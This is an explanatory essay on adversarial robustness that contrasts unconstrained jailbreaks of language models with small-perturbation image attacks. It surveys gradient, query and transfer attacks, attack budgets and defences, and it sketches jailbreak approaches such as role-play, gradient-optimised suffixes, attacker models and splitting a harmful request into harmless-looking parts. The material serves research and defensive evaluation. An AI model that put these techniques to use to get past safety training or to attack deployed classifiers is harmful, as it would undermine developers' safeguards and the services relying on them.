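# Unconstrained jailbreaks and imperceptible image attacks: how the attacker's freedom changes the value of gradients

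## What image attackers and jailbreakers are each allowed to do

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model go wrong. The best-known kind is a photograph with a faint pattern of noise added to it. A person still sees a cat, but an image classifier (a program that gives each picture one label from a fixed list) outputs "guacamole". NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces the idea back to 2004 and earlier, when researchers studied how to get spam past simple filters. In 2013 two groups independently used the model's derivatives, or gradient, to work out which small changes to an image would do the most damage, and this became the standard method for images.

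A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model give help its developers trained it to refuse, such as help with a cyberattack. Attackers compute some jailbreaks using gradients, as they do with image attacks, and these look like a line of gibberish added to the request. Many others are ordinary language, such as role-play, persuasion or a translation into another language. People who know nothing about the model's inner workings write these by hand, and language models write them as well. Nobody makes faint image noise by hand. Gradients are the normal tool for image attacks but only one option among several for jailbreaks. The fields differ most visibly in their rules, which let an image attacker change the picture only very slightly but let a jailbreaker write anything. It is not obvious how much this difference in freedom explains the difference in how attackers use gradients.

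### Gradients and access

Any study of attacks starts from a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) insist on one in their guide to testing defences, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, because without it nobody can say what counts as breaking a defence.

A classifier f takes an image as a list x of numbers, one for the strength of each colour in each pixel, and gives every label a score. A loss function L(f(x), y) turns the scores into a single number that is high when the model does badly on the true label y. During training, developers compute how the loss changes with the model's weights and adjust the weights to lower it. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values instead. For each pixel value, the gradient contains a number for how fast the loss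 rises if that value goes up a little. A single calculation gives the whole gradient.

If the attacker may change each value in an image by at most a small amount ε, then to a first approximation the loss rises most when every value changes by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. The increase is about ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives. An ordinary photograph has more than a hundred thousand values, so these small changes add up to a large effect, whereas random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. The fast gradient sign method makes this change in a single step. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and, after each one, moves any value that has changed by more than ε back to the limit. Both are gradient attacks, meaning they use the model's derivatives to decide how to change the input.

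Computing a model's gradients requires white-box access, meaning access to its weights. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's outputs, which may include scores or just the final label. That attacker can still use a query attack, which tries variants of an input and keeps those that move the output in the desired direction. Another option is a transfer attack, which computes gradients on a different model whose weights the attacker has, then submits the resulting input to the target. Transfer attacks work surprisingly often, even when the two models differ in architecture and training data. NIST also describes "gray-box" access, in which the attacker might know the architecture but not the weights. It calls black-box attacks the most practical kind and gives worst-case testing as the main reason to study white-box attacks.

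The same division applies to language models. *SoK* (2026), an evaluation of robustness against jailbreaks, lets its black-box attacker query the target through the public interface, revise prompts based on the replies (including refusals), and practise on substitute models. Its white-box attacker can also use the target's parameters and gradients. Neither may retrain the target or write the opening words of its answer.

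### Five levels of freedom

A threat model includes what the attacker knows about the model and the range of inputs the attacker may submit. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) sorts that range into five levels.

| Level | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes no person could detect | A test photograph with faint noise; no convincing real-world case |
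| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated stream of a pay-per-view boxing match, cropped or refilmed to escape copyright matching |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that would look genuine to a person | People banned from a site who disguise themselves from face-recognition cameras while guards look on |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain payload | Spam that must still deliver its advertisement |
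| Unconstrained input | Anything | A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that checks the owner's face |

In the top two rows, the attacker starts from an input that someone else supplies. In the other three, the attacker can build the input from scratch, as spammers do when they draw an image advertisement. Human onlookers also play different roles. The guards in the third row are a threat to the attacker, while the boxing fans in the second are on the pirate's side and will tolerate bad cropping.

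The standard image attack sits nearest the top, though it fits "indistinguishable" only loosely. Under the rules that Gilmer and colleagues found in well over fifty papers, the attacker starts from a picture drawn at random from the data, may change it by at most ε under some mathematical distance, and succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label (or one particular wrong label). Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but for most pictures it is a large change by the usual distances, so the rules forbid many changes that nobody would notice. To measure how much the rules leave out, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, took a classifier trained against small pixel changes and attacked it in five ways, including slight warping and recolouring. When a mistake under any of the five attacks counted against it, the classifier got 0.5%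 of pictures right.

The jailbreak belongs in the bottom row of the table. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026), a study of prompts that seek help with cyberattacks, allows the attacker any wording, though only a single turn of conversation. No rule requires the prompt to carry particular content. One could still argue for the row above, since the prompt has to convey the request somehow, much as spam has to deliver its advertisement. But that need comes from what the attacker wants back, and an attacker can sometimes get around even that by splitting a harmful request into questions that look harmless individually.

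### The two problems written out

The image attacker has a picture x with true label y, and looks for a picture x′ such that

D(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y.

D measures distance. A common choice is the ℓ∞ distance, the largest change to any single pixel value. A typical limit is 8/255, which means that no value may change by more than 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The pictures that meet the first condition form the perturbation ball around x.

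For the jailbreak, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, give a definition that, with slightly different letters, comes to this. Let T\* be the set of all finite sequences of tokens, the word fragments that language models take in and put out. Let M be the model, which turns a prompt into an answer, and r a request it ought to refuse. The attacker looks for a prompt p in T\* such that

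J(M(p), r) = 1,

where J is a judge that compares the answer with the original request and returns 1 if the answer is unsafe. There is no distance here and no ε. The prompt enters only through the answer it produces.

So the second problem does have a limit, which is on the output. A reply that avoids refusing but contains nothing useful should score 0, and so should a detailed reply about something else. *The Art of the Jailbreak* counts a success only when the answer offers explicit or actionable information in one of 14 categories of cyberattack. Such a test is awkward to apply. The judge is usually another language model, and *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on why attacks on language models are so hard to study, criticizes many set-ups for counting any answer short of a refusal as a success, even a harmless one, and adds that attacks can fool the judge too. An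 attack success rate, the share of attempted targets on which an attack succeeds, therefore means little unless the reader knows which judge was used and how many attempts were allowed.

The judge causes a second difficulty, this time with gradients. An image attacker increases the loss on the true label, which is close to what the attacker wants. There is no formula for "harmful answer" to differentiate, so gradient attacks on language models increase a stand-in, typically the probability that the answer opens with some phrase of agreement, even though a model can open that way and still say nothing useful.

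The ball can contain far more pictures than the set of prompts contains prompts. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and under the 8/255 limit each can take up to 17 levels, so the number of pictures in one ball has about 185,000 digits. The number of 100-token prompts from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 450 digits. But every picture in the ball shows the same cat, so when the jailbreaker has more freedom, it is because prompts can vary more in meaning.

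### Why a dog in place of a cat does not count

Rando and colleagues trace the difference in rules to what counts as a failure in each field. An image attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog, and the classifier would be correct to label it "dog". Carlini and colleagues, in their 2019 guide, use this to check the attacker's code. An attack allowed unlimited changes should always succeed, if only by turning the picture into a real member of another class, so one that fails has a fault. The success rate of an unlimited attack therefore doesn't measure the classifier's robustness. The rules have to keep the true label fixed while the picture changes, and allowing only small changes is a simple way to do that. With a language model, whether an answer is a failure doesn't depend on the input in this way. Instructions for building a bomb are a bad answer whatever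 the prompt, so researchers didn't need to restrict the prompt.

This explains why image researchers needed a rule, but not why they needed the ball. Laidlaw and colleagues describe an "unrestricted" alternative, in which an attack is any picture that the classifier puts in one class and people put in another. Swapping the cat for a dog doesn't count, because people also say "dog", but the attacker may crop, repaint or dress up the subject at will. The drawback is that somebody has to look at every picture. Gilmer and colleagues describe the ball as a way to avoid this. Pictures close enough to one that a person has labelled get the same label, so a computer can score attacks without anyone looking. The ball is then used for images roughly as the judge is used for jailbreaks, to decide with little effort and some error whether an attack counts. Rando, Zhang and colleagues' *Adversarial ML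 Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, an earlier workshop version of the 2026 argument, acknowledges that unrestricted image attacks have had some study, though the vast majority of research stayed with the ball.

Whether a jailbreak succeeds also depends partly on the input. If a prompt contains a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful, but the attacker has learned nothing new. Rando and colleagues raise this case and concede that there is no clear standard for which prompts are valid attacks. They also consider the opposing view that jailbreaks should be easier to defend against than image attacks, because a classifier must still label real pictures of guacamole correctly, whereas a language model only has to never output certain information. They reply that the same information can take so many forms that it is hard to define what the model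 must never output, let alone test for it.

### Real attackers and the invisible change

Gilmer and colleagues object to the image rules for a different reason, which is that hardly any real attacker needs to follow them. They looked for a real product or service where an attack would have to be indistinguishable from an original image, and found no convincing case. The standard example in the literature was a stop sign with subtle markings that would make a self-driving car misread it. Someone who wants cars to crash at a junction can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which works even in the rain and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

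Later records of real attacks fit the complaint. NIST reports that the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, by people who wore masks, used deepfakes or held up images of somebody else. The suspect in a $2.5 million fraud case that became public in 2022 had used wigs. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) examined a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites built to steal passwords. They identified 100 adversarial samples among 4,600 that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of optimisation. However, the 4,600 samples leave out any page that got past the detector without being marked as uncertain, which is where a more sophisticated attacker's work would be.

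The 2018 paper also includes a small experiment on the best defence of the time for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The defence was built to withstand ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and other researchers had failed to break it within that limit. Gilmer and colleagues instead drew a straight line across each digit at a random angle, which left the digit readable. The median number of tries before the classifier made a mistake was six, and the attack used no gradient and no knowledge of the model. MNIST is a toy problem, and the defence was designed for a different sort of change, so the figure of six should not be generalised. But the experiment does show that attacks without gradients can succeed in a few tries on images as well as on language models.

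Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that restricting attackers to a small ball around the original image is a highly limited threat model. They defend it because it is precise enough to let researchers compare results, and because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too.

### A larger set and an easier search

Loosening the rules can't make the best possible attack worse, because the attacker can still use any input the stricter rules allowed. Gilmer and colleagues call results that appear to break this principle "hardness inversion". An example is a defence that seems to hold up better against a stronger attacker, which they read as a sign that an attack got stuck. The principle also applies to access. An attacker who has the model's weights can ignore them, so the best white-box attack should never do worse than the best black-box one.

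The inequality is about the best attack that exists and doesn't help the attacker find it. Even inside the ball, computing the worst possible picture exactly is usually infeasible, and it is NP-hard in general (no known method stays fast on every large case). How many tries a search takes depends on where the attacker gets the candidates. A source's failure density, p, is the fraction of its candidates that succeed as attacks. Someone who draws candidates independently from that source will need 1/p tries on average to find one that works. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 candidates in a small set work, and that a looser rule adds another 999,000 candidates, of which 90 work. The attacker then has ten times as many successful attacks available, but drawing blindly from the whole set takes 10,000 tries on average instead of 100.

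Random sampling is hopeless when errors are very rare. Carlini and colleagues note that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a tester who runs a million of them has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing it fail. A gradient can make this rarity irrelevant by leading the attacker straight to the errors. Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, made a similar argument in a dissent attached to their 2018 paper. His colleagues had suggested that a classifier that makes mistakes over a larger volume of possible inputs should be easier to attack. Goodfellow answered that the fast gradient sign method picks out inputs that take up no volume at all, yet on most undefended models those inputs are errors with very high probability.

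### Three explanations for the success of plain language

Jailbreakers who work in ordinary language seem to have a good method of their own, semantic search, which looks through meaningful rewordings of a request rather than individual tokens or pixels. Almost all random strings of tokens would be useless to it. There are three possible explanations for its success. All three could be true at once, so we need evidence to determine how much each contributes.

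One possible reason jailbreakers manage without gradients is that they have more freedom over the input. They can change the framing, speaker, language and apparent purpose of a request, and training has to cover all of these changes. If this is the main reason, image attackers with comparable freedom should also succeed without gradients, and the line across the digit is a hint that they can. Semantic methods should also become less effective under narrower rules, such as the proposal by Boreiko and colleagues to allow only text whose word sequences are reasonably common.

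Another explanation is that text is discrete. Pixel values can change by tiny amounts, and NIST gives this continuity as the reason gradient methods apply directly to images. A token can only be replaced with a different token. The gradient predicts the effect of a tiny change, so it may be badly wrong about the effect of replacing a whole token. Suffix attacks, which append a string of optimised tokens to an unchanged request, face this obstacle. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence by showing that the text optimisers of the time failed in cases where brute force found working inputs. On models that accept images as well as text, small gradient-based changes to the image worked easily. The paper conjectured that better optimisers would give attackers the same control over text. Three years later, Rando and colleagues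 still described optimisation over tokens as extremely inefficient and close to random search. If discreteness is what limits gradients, they should become useful again when the attacker has a continuous input to the same model.

The remaining explanation is that language models are a good source of candidates. They have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including how people persuade, pretend and evade, and can produce hundreds of plausible rewordings. An attacker model is a language model that writes jailbreak attempts against another model and revises them after each reply. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) covers more than 600 pairings of attacker and target. An attacker's average success rate rose linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning, while more capable targets were harder to break. Every attacker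 worked in text and was free to reword its attempts, so neither the discreteness of text nor that freedom can explain the gap between weak and strong attackers. Some of the advantage must come from writing better candidates. However, the study compares language models only with each other, so it doesn't show how a strong attacker model would perform against a gradient attack with the same target and budget.

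## Gradients against queries for small pixel changes on ImageNet

When attackers can make only small pixel changes, those who see only the model's scores now succeed almost as often on ordinary image classifiers as those who have the weights, but having the weights still makes a large difference on classifiers trained to resist attack. These results only partly support a simple calculation, which suggests that an attacker could hardly do without gradients. Most of the evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. The attacker always has to stay inside an ℓ∞ ball around the original picture, which means that no pixel value can change by more than a fixed amount.

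### The gradient's advantage in a linear model

Take a classifier that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Suppose a classifier gives the wrong label once a weighted score rises far enough. Suppose also that every weight has the same size w, with some positive and some negative. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values.

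An attacker with the gradient knows the sign of every weight, and can raise the values with positive weights by ε and lower the others by ε. Each change adds εw to the score, for a total of 150,528 εw. If the attacker instead chooses the signs by tossing a coin, each change is equally likely to add or subtract εw. The total then averages zero, with a typical size (standard deviation) of √d × εw, or about 388 εw. The gradient step therefore moves the score about √d times as far, and always in the right direction. To match a gradient step of 4/255, random noise would have to change every pixel value by about 1,550, but those values only range from 0 to 255.

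Blind guessing is feasible only if the picture is already close to an error. If causing an error takes 1% of the full gradient effect, about one random pattern in 19,000 is enough, but if it takes 5%, only about one in 10⁸³ is.

Real classifiers are not linear, but *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proved a similar result for them. Let r be the shortest Euclidean distance from a picture to the boundary where the label changes. If the boundary is nearly flat in that region, noise in a random direction has to be about √d times r to change the label. The paper's experiments on the deep networks of the time fitted this prediction well.

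An attacker who picks m directions at random and then finds the best combination of them needs a change of about √(d/m) times r, where d is the total number of directions and r is the smallest change that works. For a 224-by-224 picture, 1% of the directions is about 1,500. An attacker who learns how the model responds along that many can succeed with a change ten times the minimum, which may still be too faint to see. If the decision boundary is close, an attacker can therefore succeed with far less than the full gradient.

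An attacker without the model's weights needs about d queries to measure the full gradient for an image with d pixel values. The attacker nudges one value, queries the model, notes how far the score moved, and repeats this for every other value. A more accurate version nudges each value both up and down, which doubles the number of queries. Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, put that number at about half a million for a picture of moderate size. An attacker with the weights gets the same information from one forward and one backward pass through the network.

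### Projected gradient descent and an estimated substitute

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, starts from the original picture or from a random point in the ball around it. Each step uses a fresh gradient, moves every pixel value by a small amount η, and puts back any value that has left the ball or the range from black to full brightness. In the notation of Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, with the sign that the ℓ∞ version uses, one step is

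x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η · sign ∇L(x⁽ᵏ⁾) )

where P is the operation that puts stray values back. The repetition matters because a gradient describes the model accurately only close to the point where the attacker computed it.

Moon and colleagues ran PGD against Inception v3, an undefended ImageNet classifier, with a maximum change of ε = 0.05 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1 and a step size of η = 0.01. PGD fooled the classifier on 99.9% of 10,000 pictures within 20 steps. A value that moves in the same direction every time reaches the limit after five steps, so the attack can use the other fifteen to change the signs of some perturbations.

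Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, kept this procedure but replaced the true gradient with an estimate from queries. Their method, NES (natural evolution strategies), adds a faint random pattern u to the whole picture and queries the model, then subtracts the same pattern and queries again. If adding the pattern raised the loss more than subtracting it did, the pattern points partly uphill. The estimate is an average of n such patterns, each weighted by the difference it made:

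g = (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [ L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ) ] uᵢ

Here σ sets how faint the patterns are. The estimate is crude. In the linear example, using 50 patterns requires 100 queries, and the resulting step moves the score five or six times as far as a typical random step. A step along the true gradient moves it 388 times as far. But the estimated step nearly always moves the score in the right direction, and the attacker can take many such steps.

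Against Inception v3, with the same ε and a limit of 10,000 queries per picture, NES succeeded on 80.3% of pictures and used an average of 1,660 queries on those. A PGD step includes a backward pass, so it is not quite comparable to a query. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), which describes a benchmark for gradient attacks, counts both forward and backward passes. By that count, PGD used 40 passes, while NES used about 40 times as many and had a lower success rate.

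Moon and colleagues then lowered ε, the limit on how far each pixel value can change. They also tested their own search method, which doesn't estimate gradients. They had noticed that PGD usually ends with almost every value changed by the full ε in one direction or the other, so their search considers only changes of +ε and −ε. It starts with large blocks of pixels, keeps the sign that raises the loss for each block, and then splits the blocks into smaller ones.

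| ε | PGD, 20 steps | NES | Block search by Moon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.9% | 80.3%, 1,660 queries | 98.5%, 722 queries |
| 0.03 | 99.9% | 74.8%, 2,049 queries | 95.9%, 1,129 queries |
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 48.2%, 3,598 queries | 81.3%, 2,141 queries |

The query counts are averages over successful attacks only, so they understate the number of queries needed where many attacks failed. PGD's success rate hardly changed with the smaller ball, while NES lost two fifths of its successes. This is direct evidence that the attacker's freedom affects the value of gradients, because the model, the kind of input and the attacks all stayed the same. But NES and the block search differed by 33 percentage points at ε = 0.01 even though neither had access to the gradient, so much of the poor performance of query attacks came from which query attack was used.

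### Random squares

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) took this further with little more than random guessing. The attack first covers the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, changing each colour in each stripe by +ε or −ε at random. It then picks a square at a random position and gives each of the three colours in it a new random sign. It queries the model and keeps the new square only if the correct label's lead over its nearest rival has shrunk. The squares start at 5% of the picture's area and get smaller on a fixed schedule.

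On ResNet-50, another undefended ImageNet classifier, the attack succeeded at ε = 0.05 on every test picture that the model had classified correctly. It took 73 queries on average, with a median of 11. These counts are far lower than the linear example would suggest is possible, because that example assumed independent random signs. The networks here are convolutional, which means their first layer slides small filters over the picture and adds up weighted values from one patch at a time. The paper proves that, for a given number of changed pixels, a square covers more complete patches than any other shape. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have derivatives of the same sign, so the effects of changing them together add up. If all the derivatives for one colour have the same sign in a square of 50 by 50 pixels, a shared change moves the linear score by 2,500 units of εw, whereas choosing the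 direction of each of the 2,500 changes by a separate coin toss typically moves it by 50.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this by removing one feature of the attack at a time. The attack needed 401 queries on average when it changed scattered pixels with independent signs, 153 when it changed squares with independent signs, and 73 when each square had one sign per colour. General knowledge about image networks thus replaced much of what the attacker would have learned from this network's gradient. The random stripes also helped. On a third network, VGG-16, the median was one query, so the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the pictures, and the failure density of these candidates must have been very high.

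At ε = 0.05, which is nearly 13 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, the changes are visible, according to the paper. At ε = 4/255 they are imperceptible, but the attack is harder. On ResNet-50 it still succeeded 99.7% of the time, but the average rose to 652 queries and the median to 213. On Inception v3 it succeeded 94.6% of the time, with an average of 1,013 queries.

Square Attack still performs well. Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, reran it at ε = 0.05 and measured 99.6% success on Inception v3 with 221 queries on average. It also succeeded on 99.9% of pictures, with 204 queries on average, against ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes a picture as a sequence of patches and is newer than the attack. Their own attack trains a tiny network during the search to predict which noise patterns will work,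 and it uses only that network's gradients. On ViT-B/16, it needed fewer queries than Square Attack at the median (79 against 102) but more on average (311 against 204).

When any misclassification counts as success, gradients save an attacker several hundred queries against an undefended classifier that reveals its scores. They save more when the allowed pixel change is small, but they are not "nearly essential" in this setting.

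### Choosing the wrong label, or seeing only labels

Everything so far concerns untargeted attacks, which succeed if the classifier gives any wrong label. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, such as "guacamole" for a cat. With 1,000 classes, a change that does this is much harder to find by chance, because most changes that push the picture away from "cat" push it towards a class other than "guacamole".

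Moon and colleagues tested attacks on Inception v3 at ε = 0.05 with randomly chosen targets, and limited query attacks to 100,000 queries. NES succeeded 99.7% of the time and averaged 16,284 queries, roughly ten times as many as it needed for untargeted attacks. PGD succeeded every time and used 200 steps. Square Attack, later introduced by Andriushchenko and colleagues, averaged 4,584 queries with no failures. So gradients are not essential for targeted attacks either, but they save thousands of queries per image. Whether that saving matters depends on the price per query and on whether anyone is monitoring the queries. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues found an image-checking service that charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries beyond a free allowance. At that rate, an average NES attack would cost about $40.

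Attacks take more queries when the service hides its scores. Ilyas and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with only the top label visible. They started from a picture of the target class and moved it gradually towards the original. In place of the score, they used the share of slightly noisy copies that kept the target label. This worked on 90% of 100 pictures, with a median of 2.7 million queries, compared with 11,550 in their attack with scores for every class. At the same price, 2.7 million queries would cost about $6,500. Label-only access is therefore enough in principle, though few attackers could afford it.

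Some defences exploit this dependence on scores. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes that a service multiply its raw scores by a random factor unknown to the attacker. A positive factor leaves the top label unchanged but makes scores hard to compare across queries. Such a defence targets the attacker's feedback and does not necessarily make the classifier's errors rarer.

### Misleading gradients

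Gradients can mislead an attacker when a defence makes them tiny or erratic without removing the classifier's errors, which researchers call gradient masking. Andriushchenko and colleagues examined an ImageNet defence that averages the model's answers over many points around the picture. At ε = 8/255, the model kept 76.1% accuracy against PGD, a gradient-based attack, but only 0.4% against Square Attack, which relies on queries alone.

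Since white-box access cannot make an attacker weaker, this result means that PGD got stuck. Croce and Hein found that one cause was the usual loss function. When a model is almost certain of the correct label, that loss becomes so flat that the computer rounds its gradient to zero. Multiplying all the model's scores by a large constant can create this problem without changing any predicted label. They designed a replacement loss that depends only on the relative gaps between scores, and a version of PGD that halves its step size when progress stalls and resumes from the best image found so far.

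The improvement could be large. With no attack, one defended model correctly classified 93.5% of images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes. Its accuracy fell to 89.5% under the improved PGD with the usual loss, 35.8% under Square Attack, and 0% under the improved PGD with the new loss. If the comparison had included only the usual loss, random squares would have seemed far better than gradients. So when a query attack beats plain PGD, the result is good evidence that the defence is weak, but poor evidence about the value of gradients.

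Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a standard test, AutoAttack. Two are improved versions of PGD, one with each loss. A third uses gradients to look for the nearest boundary, and the fourth is Square Attack with 5,000 queries. A picture counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. They ran the test on 49 deterministic defended models from recent papers. Accuracy was lower than the papers had reported for all but one model, and for 13 models it was lower by more than ten percentage points. PGD with the new loss was never more than 12 points behind the best attack on a given model, while Square Attack was up to 70 points behind.

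### Models trained to resist attack

Adversarial training has held up best as a defence. Developers attack the model throughout training and teach it to label the altered images correctly. This removes many of the errors close to the original image that make undefended models easy to attack. The target's own gradients matter most against models trained this way.

Croce and Hein gave Square Attack 5,000 queries in every case, so their results can be compared across image sizes. The table shows one adversarially trained model for each dataset. Each pixel value could change by at most 0.3 for MNIST's handwritten digits, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

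| Pictures | Values per picture | Accuracy with no attack | After the best gradient attack | After Square Attack alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 98.5% | 90.6% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 87.1% | 44.3% | 53.1% |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 63.4% | 27.7% | 46.8% |

On MNIST, Square Attack did slightly better than the gradient attacks. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded on about four fifths as many pictures as they did, and on ImageNet fewer than half as many. All four attacks together lowered ImageNet accuracy only to 27.6%, so Square Attack added almost nothing to the gradient attacks. This pattern fits the linear example, since 5,000 queries is more than six per input value on MNIST but only one for every 30 values on ImageNet. The three rows also differ in network, training and permitted change, so picture size may not fully explain the pattern.

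Some results in which query attacks match PGD on defended models also come from small pictures. Moon and colleagues' block search succeeded on 48.0% of pictures against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, compared with 47.2% for PGD, but PGD had only 20 steps. Krone and colleagues gave PGD 10,000 steps against one of the highest-ranked CIFAR-10 models, and it tied with their query attack at 18%. They used only 100 pictures, so each figure is uncertain by seven or eight points either way, and they did not run AutoAttack. Because both experiments used small pictures and plain PGD, they provide little evidence about the best gradient attack on ImageNet.

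*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested 14 black-box attacks at ε = 4/255 on defended ImageNet models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Swin-L, a large transformer, ranked highest in the paper's list. In the table, an attack succeeds if it changes the model's answer.

| Defended model | AutoAttack | Square Attack, 1,000 queries | Best pure transfer attack |
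|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.5% | 20.6% | 2.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.8% | 16.1% | 2.9% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.9% | 15.1% | 2.8% |
| Swin-L | 26.0% | 8.7% | 1.1% |

Square Attack's success rate was between a third and two fifths of AutoAttack's on each model. Its budget of only 1,000 queries may explain part of the gap. But with 5,000 queries in Croce and Hein's test, on a different defended model, it still changed the model's answer for fewer than half as many pictures as the gradient attacks did. SignFlip, a query attack that uses only the model's predicted labels, changed the answer for 4.3% of pictures on the defended ResNet-50.

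Gradients come closest to being "nearly essential" in this case, but how much they matter depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who needs only a few mistakes and can choose among many pictures could get them from even the strongest model here with random squares, but one who wants a particular picture to fail has a much better chance with the weights. A developer who used queries alone to estimate how many pictures could fail would be badly misled, because Square Attack would make Swin-L look about three times as safe as it is.

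### Gradients from another model

Djilani and colleagues' most striking result is for LGV, a transfer attack that continues training a substitute model at a high learning rate, saves several versions along the way and computes its gradients on those. Its success rate fell from 87.39% on an undefended ResNet-50 to 2.17% on an adversarially trained one. The exact figures vary within the paper, but the drop is large in every version. With a different substitute, LGV reached 90.11% on the undefended model, and the results for the defended one include 1.33% and 2.92%.

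LGV uses gradients throughout, but takes them from a model other than the one under attack, so this result does not show that attacks without gradients fail. On the same defended ResNet-50, Square Attack used no gradients and did more than five times as well as any pure transfer attack. AutoAttack, which used the defended model's own gradients, did about fifteen times as well. Adversarial training left the defended model's gradients informative but made the gradients of ordinary models a poor guide to them.

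Djilani and colleagues tested this by computing the gradients on a substitute that was also adversarially trained. This raised the success rate of transfer attacks on defended targets by more than six percentage points on average. The success rate of GHOST, an attack that randomly varies the connections inside its substitute, rose from 0.53% to 8.16% against Swin-L. On an undefended target, the same switch lowered the success rate of transfer attacks by 35 points on average. The researchers also compared gradient directions over 1,000 pictures and found that defended models agreed more with one another than with undefended ones, even when their designs were very different.

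The strongest attack on Swin-L without access to its weights was BASES, which computes gradients on a group of substitute models and queries the target to decide how much each substitute should count. It succeeded on 1.26% of images with undefended substitutes and on 12.55% when two defended models were added to the group. The higher rate beat Square Attack's 8.65% and was about half of what AutoAttack achieved with Swin-L's own gradients.

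## Rotated and shifted images, where random trials beat gradients

When an attacker may only rotate a picture and shift it a little, ten random tries do much more damage than 200 gradient steps. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) found this in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, using ordinary classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On the same kind of pictures and classifiers, a well-designed gradient attack almost never did worse than random guessing when the attacker could only make small changes to pixel values.

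### Three searches over three numbers

The attacker chooses an angle θ of up to 30 degrees in either direction, a horizontal shift δu and a vertical shift δv. Each shift can be about 10% of the picture's size, which means 3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 24 on ImageNet. With the centre of the picture at (0, 0), the pixel at (u, v) moves to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

Black fills any gaps at the edges. A person usually sees much the same picture, although the change far exceeds the standard limit on pixel changes.

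Most pixels land between two positions on the new picture, so the program blends neighbouring values. The picture therefore changes smoothly with the two shifts and the angle, and an attacker with the weights can compute how the loss responds to each. The gradient search starts from a random setting and takes 200 steps to increase the loss. The random search draws ten settings and keeps the one on which the classifier does worst. The grid search tries all 775 combinations of five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles. The random and grid searches need only the classifier's outputs.

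| Accuracy on standard models | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| One random setting | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| 200 gradient steps | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Worst of 10 random settings | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Grid of 775 settings | 2.80% | 31.42% |

The gradient search took 200 steps and did no better than a single random setting. It also used about 40 times as much computation as ten random tries, since each step takes a forward and a backward pass. The gradient search helped more on a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist small pixel changes, where it lowered accuracy to 33.24%, compared with 58.33% for one random setting. But ten random tries lowered it to 19.38%, and the grid lowered it to 6.02%.

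Rotating a picture can push part of the object out of the frame, which might explain the errors. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by adding a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view. The grid search still lowered accuracy to 6.55% on CIFAR-10 and 15.38% on ImageNet.

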